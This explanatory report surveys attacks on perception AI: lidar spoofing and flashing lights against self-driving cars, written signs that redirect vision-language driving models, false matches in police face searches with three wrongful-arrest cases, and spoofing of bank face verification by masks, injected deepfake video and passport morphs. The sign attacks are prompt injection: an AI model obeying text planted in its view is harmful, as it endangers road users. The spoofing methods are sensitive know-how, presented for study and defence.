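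Sato and colleagues next tested a small self-driving development vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. With no attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the car, at a speed the team limited to 5 km/h to avoid damage. In another run, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

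Autoware's object detection in these runs grouped nearby lidar points into clusters instead of using a neural network, so repairing a network would not have prevented the collision. Once an object's points are missing, later software has little data with which to detect it. The points that remain after such an attack are close to random noise, so *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) works from the sensor's raw signal instead.

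That noise is easy to recognise, and Sato and colleagues suggest that a car should check for it and slow down. Tesla's software must do the same when glare blinds a camera. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence against another kind of attack, which shifts a car's estimate of its own position. The defence uses motion sensors already common in such vehicles. If the lidar data imply a movement that these sensors did not register, the system can treat the lidar data as unreliable.

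### Flashing lights and projected images

Some attacks on cameras need no computed pattern. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied emergency lights after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed a Honda Civic fitted with red and blue lights, using the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, with the lights off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. Four detectors scored the car steadily above 0.9 with the lights off. When the lights flashed, the scores fluctuated, and three of the detectors dropped below 0.4 at times.

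Flashing lights scatter inside the lens and change the brightness of the whole picture from one frame to the next. The effect was strongest in the dark, and adding tracking software did not remove it. Methods that remove flare from photographs improved the picture but did not help the detectors much. Running a retrained copy of the detector alongside the original worked better, and the system kept everything the original had found. On two detectors, this raised the average score for a car by 0.20.

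Feldman and colleagues used footage from Tesla's camera but tested four public detectors, and they acknowledge that their results may not explain the Tesla crashes, which were accidents, not attacks. NHTSA told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing lights. Tesla replied that its rewards for reporting security flaws do not cover adversarial changes to the environment. Yet the lights on a police car on a hard shoulder and lights an attacker bought online would produce the same wrong output, and a fix for one would work for the other.

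Projectors and screens can also show a camera things that are not there. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a vehicle mistook projected traffic signs for real ones. Ben Nassi and colleagues reported in 2020 that a commercially available Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the road when a stop sign flashed up in a billboard advertisement. They observed how the car behaved as well as what it displayed.

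### Written messages that redirect a driving model

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and can describe a scene or propose what to do next. Because these models can read, an attacker may be able to mislead them with written words alone. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects next to misleading words. The words reduced accuracy by an average of 26 per cent across 99 models, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026). Models with larger language components were less vulnerable, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

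*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tests signs whose wording tells the model what to do, a more direct attack than making it misname an object. A program searches automatically for effective wording. In tests on models for autonomous driving, emergency drone landing and tracking objects from the air, and on a real robotic vehicle, the attack consistently beat earlier ones. The driving result comes from a research agent and does not necessarily apply to robotaxis on the road, whose makers publish little about how their software handles text.

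*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text that makes a model reason for too long. Even a correct answer may then arrive too late for the car to brake.

A driving system cannot ignore all writing, because drivers have to obey some of it. A "road closed" sign, for example, may be the only warning of a collapsed bridge. The system has to determine whether a message comes from someone entitled to direct traffic, and a good forgery can deceive people as well.

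### Component tests and whole-vehicle tests

Researchers who publish attacks usually reason that defeating a car's detector endangers the car, because the car relies on it. Critics answer that the later stages absorb many errors. Tracking can bridge a few missed frames, radar may register what a camera misses, and a detailed map may already contain the stop sign. *SoK* (2022), a review of AI security in autonomous driving, found that 74.6 per cent of studies had tested components alone. One reason is that a test vehicle can cost $250,000. The review also cites a case in which an attack that succeeded on up to 98 per cent of a detector's outputs could still fail to affect tracking.

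Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested the critics' argument. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them at different distances and measured how often four detectors found them. They then used those detection rates to simulate a car with its own tracking, planning and control, driving at 25 to 35 mph. One attack had hidden the sign from its detector 71.2 per cent of the time, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign under any of the attacks.

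The attacks had mostly worked at distances that didn't affect whether the car stopped. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres from the sign one of the detectors still found it in 90.4 per cent of frames under attack. By then the tracker was already following the sign and would not lose it. The researchers then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that determine whether a car stops, and the rate of violations rose by around 70 percentage points. The critics were therefore right about the attacks published up to then, but tracking does not make a car safe from an attacker who takes it into account.

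According to *SoK* (2025), a later review of sensor attacks, erasing an object from lidar data can cause a collision only if the system gives lidar more weight than its other sensors and the attack continues without a break while the object is close. Sato and colleagues kept an attack going without a break at 60 km/h, at least down to 20 metres. It is uncertain whether robotaxis give lidar more weight, because their makers don't publish how they weigh their sensors. Maps help with stop signs, which don't move, but they can't show where pedestrians are.

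The main experiments measured quite different things:

| Test | What the researchers tested | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Two research classifiers, on video from a moving car | The label on each frame |
| Feldman and colleagues | Four public detectors, on footage from in-car cameras | The detection score |
| Wang and colleagues, commercial test | Four cars on sale, at 5 mph | The sign on the driver's display |
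| Sato and colleagues, high-speed test | A lidar on a human-driven car, at up to 60 km/h | Whether software detected the pedestrian |
| Wang and colleagues, simulation | A simulated car, at 25 to 35 mph | Whether it ran the stop sign |
| Sato and colleagues, Autoware test | A self-driving development vehicle, at 5 and 15 km/h | Whether it stopped or crashed |

Only the tests in the last two rows measured the error's effect on the vehicle's movement. One was in simulation, and in the other the vehicle was moving at little more than walking pace when it hit the inflatable car. These tests and the Tesla that stopped for a billboard show that an attack can control what a vehicle does, but they are too few to estimate how often an attack on a robotaxi at normal speed would succeed. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found little research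 into why some attacks cause an error in one component without changing the vehicle's behavior. A carmaker would need to know this to decide which stage to strengthen.

No malicious attack of the kinds tested here appears to have been documented on a public road. The closest known cases are much cruder. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, though it isn't clear that the software made an error, since there was a real cone in front of the car. Someone who only wants to cause a crash can throw a rock, which costs far less than the lidar equipment. Sato and colleagues reply that an attacker might want to discredit the technology, and they see no major technical obstacle to using their system on public roads. An attack could also go unrecognised, because an investigator who finds a pedestrian missing from the sensor data may suspect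 a faulty sensor before a roadside laser.

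## False matches in police face searches

People have time to catch an error in a police face search, whereas a car has to act on its software's output within seconds. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, obtained a warrant to arrest a man named Robert Dillon seven and a half months after receiving a false match for him. According to his lawsuit, they learned several things that pointed to his innocence and told the judge none of them. One reason people miss such errors is that a search of millions of faces tends to find an innocent person who really does look like the suspect, and the resemblance can then convince detectives and witnesses.

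### From a photograph to a list of names

Face identification means searching for one face in a gallery of many stored faces. Police start with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that is often a frame from a security camera. Software finds the face, resizes and straightens it, and passes it to a deep neural network. The network produces a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a vector or template, rather than a score for each class. In training, a program adjusts the weights so that vectors from two photographs of one person point in nearly the same direction and vectors from photographs of different people point in different directions, but nobody decides what each number stands for.

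The system already holds a vector for every face in the gallery, so a search only has to compare vectors. A common measure is cosine similarity:

*s*(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *aₙbₙ*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of the vector *a*. The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are nearly at right angles. If each face were described by two numbers instead of hundreds, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) would score 0.6.

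For an investigation, the system usually ranks the gallery by score and returns the top faces, which can number in the dozens or even hundreds. Some systems leave out scores below a threshold. Without a threshold, the search always returns someone, even if the culprit's photograph isn't in the gallery. Live systems instead compare each passer-by with a watchlist of wanted people and send an alert only when a score passes the threshold.

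### Why large galleries produce lookalikes

Let *p* be the false match rate, the chance that the system scores two different people above the threshold, and let *N* be the number of faces in the gallery. If the culprit isn't in it, every comparison could produce a false match, and

*expected number of false matches* = *pN*

A single comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *p*. If the comparisons are independent, all of them avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so

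*chance of at least one false match* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Even with a false match rate of one in a million, a search of a ten-million-face gallery produces ten false matches on average. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000.

| Faces in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 38.5 million | 38.5 | Practically certain |
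| 60 billion | 60,000 | Practically certain |

The last two rows are the sizes of real galleries. FACES, a database run by the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, and at least 196 law enforcement agencies could search it. These figures come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, filed on Dillon's behalf. The company Clearview AI has collected more than 60 billion images from websites and social media, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. The rate of one in a million is an illustration, and the best systems have far lower rates with good photographs. Halving the rate would still leave five false matches in the gallery of ten million.

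The expected number holds whether or not the comparisons are independent, as long as *p* is the true average. The second formula requires independence, which fails in several ways. If a gallery holds ten photographs of one man, a suspect who resembles him may produce ten false matches at once. Siblings also look alike, and a blurred probe contains so little detail that it may score fairly high against many faces. Suppose one probe in ten is poor and produces 100 false matches, while the other nine produce none. The average is still ten per search, but only 10 per cent of searches produce any false matches, instead of nearly all of them. An average false match rate is therefore a poor guide to the results from a bad photograph, which is often the only kind police have.

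### Why an 85 per cent match is not an 85 per cent probability

Vendors often convert similarity scores into percentages. Software gave an 85 per cent match for Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whom police in Jacksonville took for a car thief. That figure, like the 90 per cent reported for the Kenwood alert, measures how close two vectors are, not the probability that two photographs show the same person. Another company's software might give the same photographs 60 or 97.

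Working out a probability requires two further facts, namely how often innocent people score that high and how likely it is that the culprit is in the gallery at all. Let *q* be the chance that he is in it, and *h* the chance that the system scores him above the threshold if he is. Over many searches,

*share of returned faces that show the culprit* = *qh* / (*qh* + *pN*)

Suppose *q* is 0.5, *h* is 0.9 and *p* is one in a million. In a gallery of 10,000 faces, 98 per cent of the returned faces are correct matches. With the same network and threshold, only 4 per cent are correct in a gallery of ten million.

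An officer who looks only at the top candidate will be right more than 4 per cent of the time, because the culprit's photograph, if it is in the database, usually scores higher than those of his lookalikes. If it isn't in the database, the top candidate is innocent, however high the score.

### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake card

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the cards through Clearview AI. The search returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. The police do not seem to have published a score for the match.

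West Fargo's police decided that the match wasn't enough to seek charges, but they shared it with Fargo's police. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, a Fargo detective compared the suspect with Lipps's social media and driving licence photographs, and the department submitted the case to prosecutors. Fargo's detectives had also wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched with the banks' surveillance pictures. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, admitted this error and pointed out that the photograph on a fake card might not show the person using it.

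This makes it hard to say what the network got wrong. It may have confused Lipps with another woman whose picture was on the card. But if the forger had copied Lipps's own picture from the internet, the match would have been correct, and a better network would still have led police to her. The bank footage was the better evidence. Lipps says in her lawsuit that the woman in it had different features and a different build, and lacked the tattoo that Lipps has on her neck.

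US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July, while she was looking after a neighbour's children. According to the police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), she reached the county jail in Fargo on 30 October and left on 24 December. She therefore spent 163 days in custody, 108 in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota. News reports give figures ranging from four to six months.

The face match may not account for all 163 days Angela Lipps spent in jail. Court records indicate that part of her detention in Tennessee concerned probation violations in an unrelated matter, Gulf News reports. Fargo police said they could not tell whether she was held there because of the probation violation or because she fought extradition, according to IBTimes UK's *Tennessee Grandmother Angela Lipps Jailed After AI Facial Recognition Error*. Slow paperwork also contributed. Tennessee authorities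 did not tell the sheriff's office in Fargo until October that she had agreed to extradition, according to *Zaradi UI so jo aretirali za kazniva dejanja v državi*, a Slovene report that relays CNN's coverage. Fargo police say they did not learn until 5 December that she was in the local jail, but her lawyers say they have seen an email of 14 July telling North Dakota officers about the arrest.

Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee while the thief was in Fargo. Her lawyer told the police about this evidence on 12 December. Eleven days later, the detective, the prosecutor and a judge agreed to drop the charges "without prejudice", which means that prosecutors could charge her again. By then, according to her lawsuit, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

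Zibolski complained that news coverage left out context, but he acknowledged errors, and Fargo's police stopped using information from West Fargo's system. Under the Fargo Police Department's written policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, officers are to submit every probe image from an incident, partly to get a "broader pool of potential suspects". That would have put the bank footage into the search. But each extra image also brings its own lookalikes, so submitting more images helps mainly if detectives look for a name that comes up repeatedly. Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million on 15 September 2026. The city would not comment.

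### Jalil Richardson's time cards

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park and then learned it was stolen. The seller had shown him a fake Georgia identity card. According to the San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man*, an investigator ran a face search on images from the card and the car park's video, and the software returned a man named Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte.

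Police then showed a photo line-up to the buyer and the buyer's brother, and both picked Richardson. According to Action News Jax, a local television station, prosecutors said the 85 per cent match and the two identifications established probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. But his time cards showed he had been at work when the thief was selling the car. Richardson says nobody contacted him to ask whether he had even been in Florida.

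Richardson spent 86 days in custody, first 33 in North Carolina and then 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. The ACLU's court filing and Richardson himself, in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his*, both give the total as "nearly three months". Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Richardson says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

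The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that facial recognition is one tool among many and that it would be wrong to assume it was the deciding factor. That may be narrowly true, since prosecutors also relied on two witnesses, but those witnesses saw Richardson's photograph only because the software had selected it.

### Robert Dillon and the 93 per cent match

Dillon's case has the most detailed public record, though most of it is his side's allegations. On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security video as it played on a computer screen. In the photographs, the suspect's face was small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. According to the complaint, police probably used these photographs for the face search instead of exporting a clean frame from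 the video.

On 15 December, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed the investigating officer to report a 93 per cent match with Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The officer phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon told him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon recalls the officer replying that he was convinced.

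In January, police showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who wrote that she was 100 per cent sure it was Dillon. She had been busy during the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. But she knew the man as a regular customer, and Dillon was unlikely to be one because he lived 300 miles away. An analyst also checked the county's number-plate cameras for Dillon's two vehicles and found neither on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

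The officer then made no entries in the file for six months. His warrant application in July 2024 included the 93 per cent figure and the manager's identification. According to the complaint, it left out the phone call, the number-plate search, the image's poor quality and the fact that the suspect was a regular. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August, and a deputy arrested Dillon at his home later that month. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to raise the bond. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

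When Action News Jax asked Sheriff T.K. Waters about the case in 2025, he said he would probably throw anyone out of his office who offered a face match alone as probable cause. Jacksonville Beach's written policy also calls face matches investigative leads, but according to the complaint, the policy doesn't tell officers how to check them.

### The trouble with line-ups

In two of these three cases, police had a witness as well as a match. This looks like independent confirmation, and usually isn't.

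A photo line-up normally consists of one suspect and several fillers, who are people the police know to be innocent. Officers choose fillers who look like the suspect so that he doesn't stand out. When the suspect comes from a face search, the software has selected him from a huge gallery because he resembles the culprit. Because the fillers were matched to him rather than to the culprit, they probably look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who genuinely remembers the culprit will therefore tend to pick the suspect, even if he is innocent.

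The strength of an identification depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. In an invented example, witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary innocent one 10 per cent of the time, so an identification multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 50 per cent of the time, it multiplies the odds by only 1.2. For a suspect with a 10 per cent chance of being guilty before the line-up, an identification raises that chance to 40 per cent in the ordinary case and about 12 per cent in the lookalike case.

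A second witness adds little if both witnesses are responding to the same resemblance, as the buyer and his brother may have been in Richardson's case. Having an expert look at the pictures does not help much either. According to the ACLU's complaint, professional facial examiners were wrong about 30 per cent of the time on average in simulated searches.

The Eurasia Review opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes a useful test, which is to ask what would still connect the person to the crime if the software's suggestion were removed from the file. Judging by the complaint, nothing would have connected Dillon to the crime without it. Detroit adopted a similar rule in a 2024 settlement, under which a match and a line-up that follows from it are not enough to justify a warrant.

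### Fifteen known arrests

The ACLU's latest count, in its July 2026 filing, is 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on a false match. In more than half, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. That September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group that studies police accountability, put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*, which relays a Fox News report.

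Nobody publishes a national total of face searches by American police, so the 15 wrongful arrests can't be converted into an error rate. The 15 is also a minimum. People can only report such an arrest if they learn that police used the software, and an ACLU lawyer quoted in the same article says officers sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about it. Cases can also take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in June 2021 on a Maryland warrant, and her case became public in April 2026. Her lawyers say she spent six months in jail. That would be longer than Lipps's detention, which Lipps's lawyers had described as the longest of its kind in the country. More arrests from 2024 and 2025 may well become public.

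### What laboratory tests measure

Tests with a known number of searches can measure error rates, at least for the software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs continuing tests of algorithms that companies submit. In one of them, it searches a gallery of 1.6 million people's mugshots, with the threshold set so that about 3 in 1,000 searches for someone who is not in the gallery return any candidates. At that setting, the leading algorithms miss well under 1 per cent of the people who are in the gallery.

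Dividing 0.003 by 1.6 million gives a false match rate of about two in a billion, about 500 times lower than the rate in the table above. At that rate, searching 38.5 million faces would produce a false match about once in 14 searches, and searching 60 billion would produce more than a hundred per search. But these results come from cooperative subjects in good light. A phone picture of a screen is much harder to match, and an investigator who asks for the top 50 candidates with no threshold will get 50 faces however good the algorithm is.

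Error rates also differ between groups of people. In 2019, NIST's Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka reported that many algorithms for comparing two photographs made false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others. In searches of US mugshots, Black women had the highest rate of false matches. The gaps varied greatly between algorithms, and some of the most accurate showed hardly any difference between groups.

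British police were using a face search algorithm whose false match rate differed greatly between demographic groups. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that searches the Police National Database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one of the settings tested, 0.04 per cent of searches for a white person who wasn't in the gallery returned a false match, compared with 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women.

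*The Guardian* reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold after learning of the problem, and that the share of searches returning a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 per cent. The chiefs reversed the change after forces complained about losing leads. The Home Office says it has bought a replacement algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

### Live cameras in Western Australia

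In its 2026 trial of live facial recognition, Western Australia's police force scanned more than 905,000 faces and got 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to Eurasia Review. The force gives its rate of incorrect alerts as 0.0009 per cent, which is the number of wrong alerts as a share of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate is 3.8 per cent.

Both figures are correct. The first is the risk of a wrong alert for a person who walks past the camera, about 1 in 113,000. The second is the chance that an officer who has just received an alert is looking at the wrong person, about 1 in 26. The second figure matters more when deciding what to do about an alert, and it depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If the same cameras had scanned a crowd with a tenth as many wanted people, they would have sent about 20 correct alerts and still about eight wrong ones. The share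 of wrong alerts would have risen to 28 per cent with no change in the software.

Neither figure includes wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. Still, 201 correct alerts out of 209 is a good result, and the conditions help explain it. A watchlist is usually far smaller than a gallery of driving licences, so each face has fewer chances to match a stranger. The officer can also compare the photograph with the person in front of them, and under the force's policy an alert alone is not grounds for arrest.

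### The police case

Police argue that the technology finds people they would otherwise miss. Western Australia's force reported 79 arrests in the first three months of its trial. The British Home Office says that live cameras contributed to 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025. It also says that British forces run more than 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database.

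These figures show that police use the technology heavily, and the live systems clearly find wanted people. They are weaker evidence that searches like those in Fargo and Jacksonville work. A count of searches doesn't show how many produced the right name, and an arrest may turn out to be a mistake, as Dillon's did. According to Lipps's lawsuit, a West Fargo police captain called facial recognition "close to a last-ditch effort". Detectives understandably turn to it when they have a picture of a thief and no name, but in such cases they also have the least other evidence to help them catch a false match.

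Witnesses also pick innocent people out of line-ups, and did so long before police had face search software. A fair test of the software would compare wrongful arrests after face searches with wrongful arrests in similar cases without them, but no police force appears to publish either figure.

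## Impostors accepted by face verification

When a bank asks a new customer for a selfie, its software compares the selfie with a single photograph. If nobody is trying to cheat, this is far less likely to produce a false match than a detective's search of millions of faces for the person in a security-camera picture. But someone who wants to open an account in a stranger's name can choose what the software receives, and may already have bought a good photograph of the victim.

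Face verification checks a face against one claimed identity. Phones, passport gates and banks use it. An impostor who is wrongly accepted can empty the victim's accounts or borrow in the victim's name, while a wrong rejection locks people out of their own accounts.

### Matching and liveness

A remote identity check makes two separate judgements. Matching determines whether the face belongs to the claimed person, and liveness detection determines whether a live person is in front of the camera. In the online customer checks that *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes, an applicant has to pass both. If *s* is the similarity score between the selfie and the photograph on the identity document, and *v* is the liveness score, the system accepts the applicant when

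*s* ≥ *t* and *v* ≥ *u*

where *t* and *u* are thresholds that the operator or vendor sets. Matching uses the same face vectors and similarity scores as a police search, and it has two error rates:

*false match rate* = pairs of different people that score *t* or more / all pairs of different people

*false non-match rate* = same-person pairs that score below *t* / all same-person pairs

Raising *t* lowers the first rate and raises the second. With invented numbers:

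| Threshold *t* | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.01% | 2% |

Raising the match threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 keeps out 99 of every 100 impostors who used to get in, but turns away 20 times as many genuine customers as before.

The false match rate also depends on which impostors the testers try. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 16 commercial matching systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim, and only seven systems kept the rate acceptably low. Three systems rejected more than half of genuine users.

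One vendor, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, or one in 5,000. The risk to any one account is low, but a thief with 5,000 stolen identities, all from people demographically similar to the thief, could expect about one to match. As with searches of a large gallery, more comparisons give more chances of a false match.

Liveness detection has its own two error rates, the share of attacks it accepts and the share of live people it rejects. Moving *u* lowers one and raises the other. Suppose it accepts 3 per cent of attacks and rejects 5 per cent of live people, while matching has a false match rate of 0.01 per cent and a false non-match rate of 1 per cent. Genuine customers have to pass both checks, so the system rejects 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 of them, or about 6 per cent. Impostors who show their own faces pass matching once in 10,000 tries. Impostors who hold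 up the victim's photograph pass matching nearly every time, so they succeed about as often as liveness detection accepts an attack, which is 3 per cent of the time. A false match rate a hundred times lower would not change that.

### Which judgement goes wrong

| What the attacker uses | Matching | Liveness detection |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph, replayed video or mask of the victim | Often right, because the image does show the claimed person | Wrong |
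| Synthetic video of the victim, fed in instead of the camera's picture | Often right, for the same reason | Wrong |
| A passport photograph that blends two faces | Accepts both people | Right |
| Eyeglasses with a computed pattern | Wrong | Right |
| A forged document with the attacker's own photograph | Right | Right |

In the last row, both networks are correct. The selfie and the document show the same live person, but the bank wrongly trusts the document. Software that checks documents is a weak defence, judging by another part of the DHS programme. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that none of the seven systems tested was robust. Only one met the target for rejecting false documents, and a different one met the target for accepting real ones.

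### Photographs, screens and masks

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a working camera a fake face, such as a printed photograph, a video playing on a tablet or a silicone mask. Passive detectors check the picture alone for signs of a fake, while active ones require the user to perform an action such as blinking or turning their head.

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers for NIST. They used about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still images, which the developers had never seen. The table gives the best result any algorithm achieved on each impersonation attack.

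| Attack | Attacks missed when the detector rejects 1% of genuine images | Genuine images rejected when the detector misses 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with its edges and the attacker's hands out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

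NIST kept the attacks secret to discourage developers from tuning their algorithms to specific ones, and later named only those that several developers could detect well. Every algorithm's error rate rose when the edges of the photograph or tablet were out of view, which suggests that the algorithms had relied partly on detecting hands and frames.

The table overstates how well any single algorithm performs, because different algorithms produced the best results in different rows. A bank that buys one of them will get worse results in some rows than the table shows. Combining the scores of four good algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every impersonation attack. The mask result rests on only 207 images, and a detector that misses 1 per cent of masks would still have about a one-in-eight chance of catching all 207.

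Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports the results of 2025 DHS tests of complete liveness products, six active and twelve passive. Eight passive products met the limit for rejecting genuine users, but only one met the requirement for stopping attacks. That product, from Paravision, accepted 1.7 per cent of attacks and rejected under 0.5 per cent of genuine users. Three active products met the requirement for stopping attacks. One of them stopped every attack but rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users, slightly over the limit.

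Products differed even more in an earlier DHS test. Four stopped every attack, while one had an error rate of 88 per cent on screens and printouts, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median error rate was 2 per cent. A bank therefore learns very little from a vendor's statement that its product includes liveness detection.

Vendors have a commercial reason to favour convenience, since genuine customers vastly outnumber attackers and complain when the software rejects them. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured how often detectors reject genuine users outside good conditions. They photographed 634 paid volunteers with three smartphone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive detectors, which the vendors had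 set to reject 1 per cent of genuine users.

In office lighting, with staff guiding them, seven of the nine detectors rejected fewer than 3 per cent of volunteers on every phone. When an app took the picture automatically, four detectors met that mark. In near-darkness only one did, and one detector that had rejected almost nobody in office light rejected 66 per cent of iPhone users. The study didn't measure attacks, but if a bank responds to complaints about such rejections by lowering *u*, it will also let in more attackers.

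### Video that bypasses the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds the software a digital video in place of the camera's picture. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two versions. The attacker may play a prepared video of the victim, or may sit in front of a real camera while software replaces their face with the victim's in real time. During a live face swap, the attacker can follow instructions to blink or turn, so a check that relies on movement may not stop the attack. Injected video also may not contain a paper edge or screen reflection for a detector to find.

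Shanghai prosecutors brought a case against two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, over a scheme that had run since 2018. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market and used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. An altered phone then sent the video to a government identity check without turning on its camera. The group's shell company used the verified identities to issue false tax invoices worth 500 million yuan ($76.2 million).

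That sum, which headlines often quote, is the face value of the invoices, and the group's income and the tax lost would both have been smaller. The matching network may have made no mistake, since the pictures came from photographs of real people. A suspect described the failure quite precisely, telling investigators that the system had accepted that he was in front of the camera.

CNN reported on a later group of cases, which Hong Kong police described at a briefing in February 2024. Criminals had used eight lost identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts. On at least 20 occasions, deepfakes of the cards' owners had tricked face recognition software. The police gave no total for the money lost in these cases.

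The NIST test of liveness detectors did not cover injection, so a product can score perfectly on it and still accept an injected video. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), the updated European standard for remote identity checks requires independent tests of injection detection. The paper also proposes using the phone's motion sensors as an extra check. A hand always shakes a little, while a phone in a mount stays unusually still and a simulated phone on a desktop computer may produce no motion data at all. The researchers tested this on stand-ins for real attacks and acknowledge that they did not do a complete evaluation under the standard.

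### One passport for two people

A morph is a photograph that blends two or more faces. If a passport office prints a morph of two people on a genuine passport, both may be able to travel with it. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, trace the problem to offices that let applicants supply their own photographs. A morph works best when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race, because a border officer will see a resemblance to either of them.

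Geometry helps explain why matching software accepts both people. Suppose the vectors for two unrelated people are at right angles, and so score 0 against each other. A vector exactly halfway between them scores 0.71 with each. If the threshold is 0.5, the morph matches both people. A threshold above 0.71 would reject the morph, but would also reject many travellers whose passport photographs are nine years old. Real networks won't place a morph exactly halfway, but the same problem arises whenever it is close enough to both.

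Leading developers have markedly cut their matchers' miss rates on ordinary photographs over seven years, but the matchers' vulnerability to morphs has improved little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, a 2026 report on a talk by NIST's Mei Ngan. NIST measures this vulnerability as the share of morphs that match both people when the matcher's false match rate is one in 10,000, according to its *FATE MORPH*. Ngan hopes that work on telling twins apart will help, since it would require networks to respond to small differences they now ignore.

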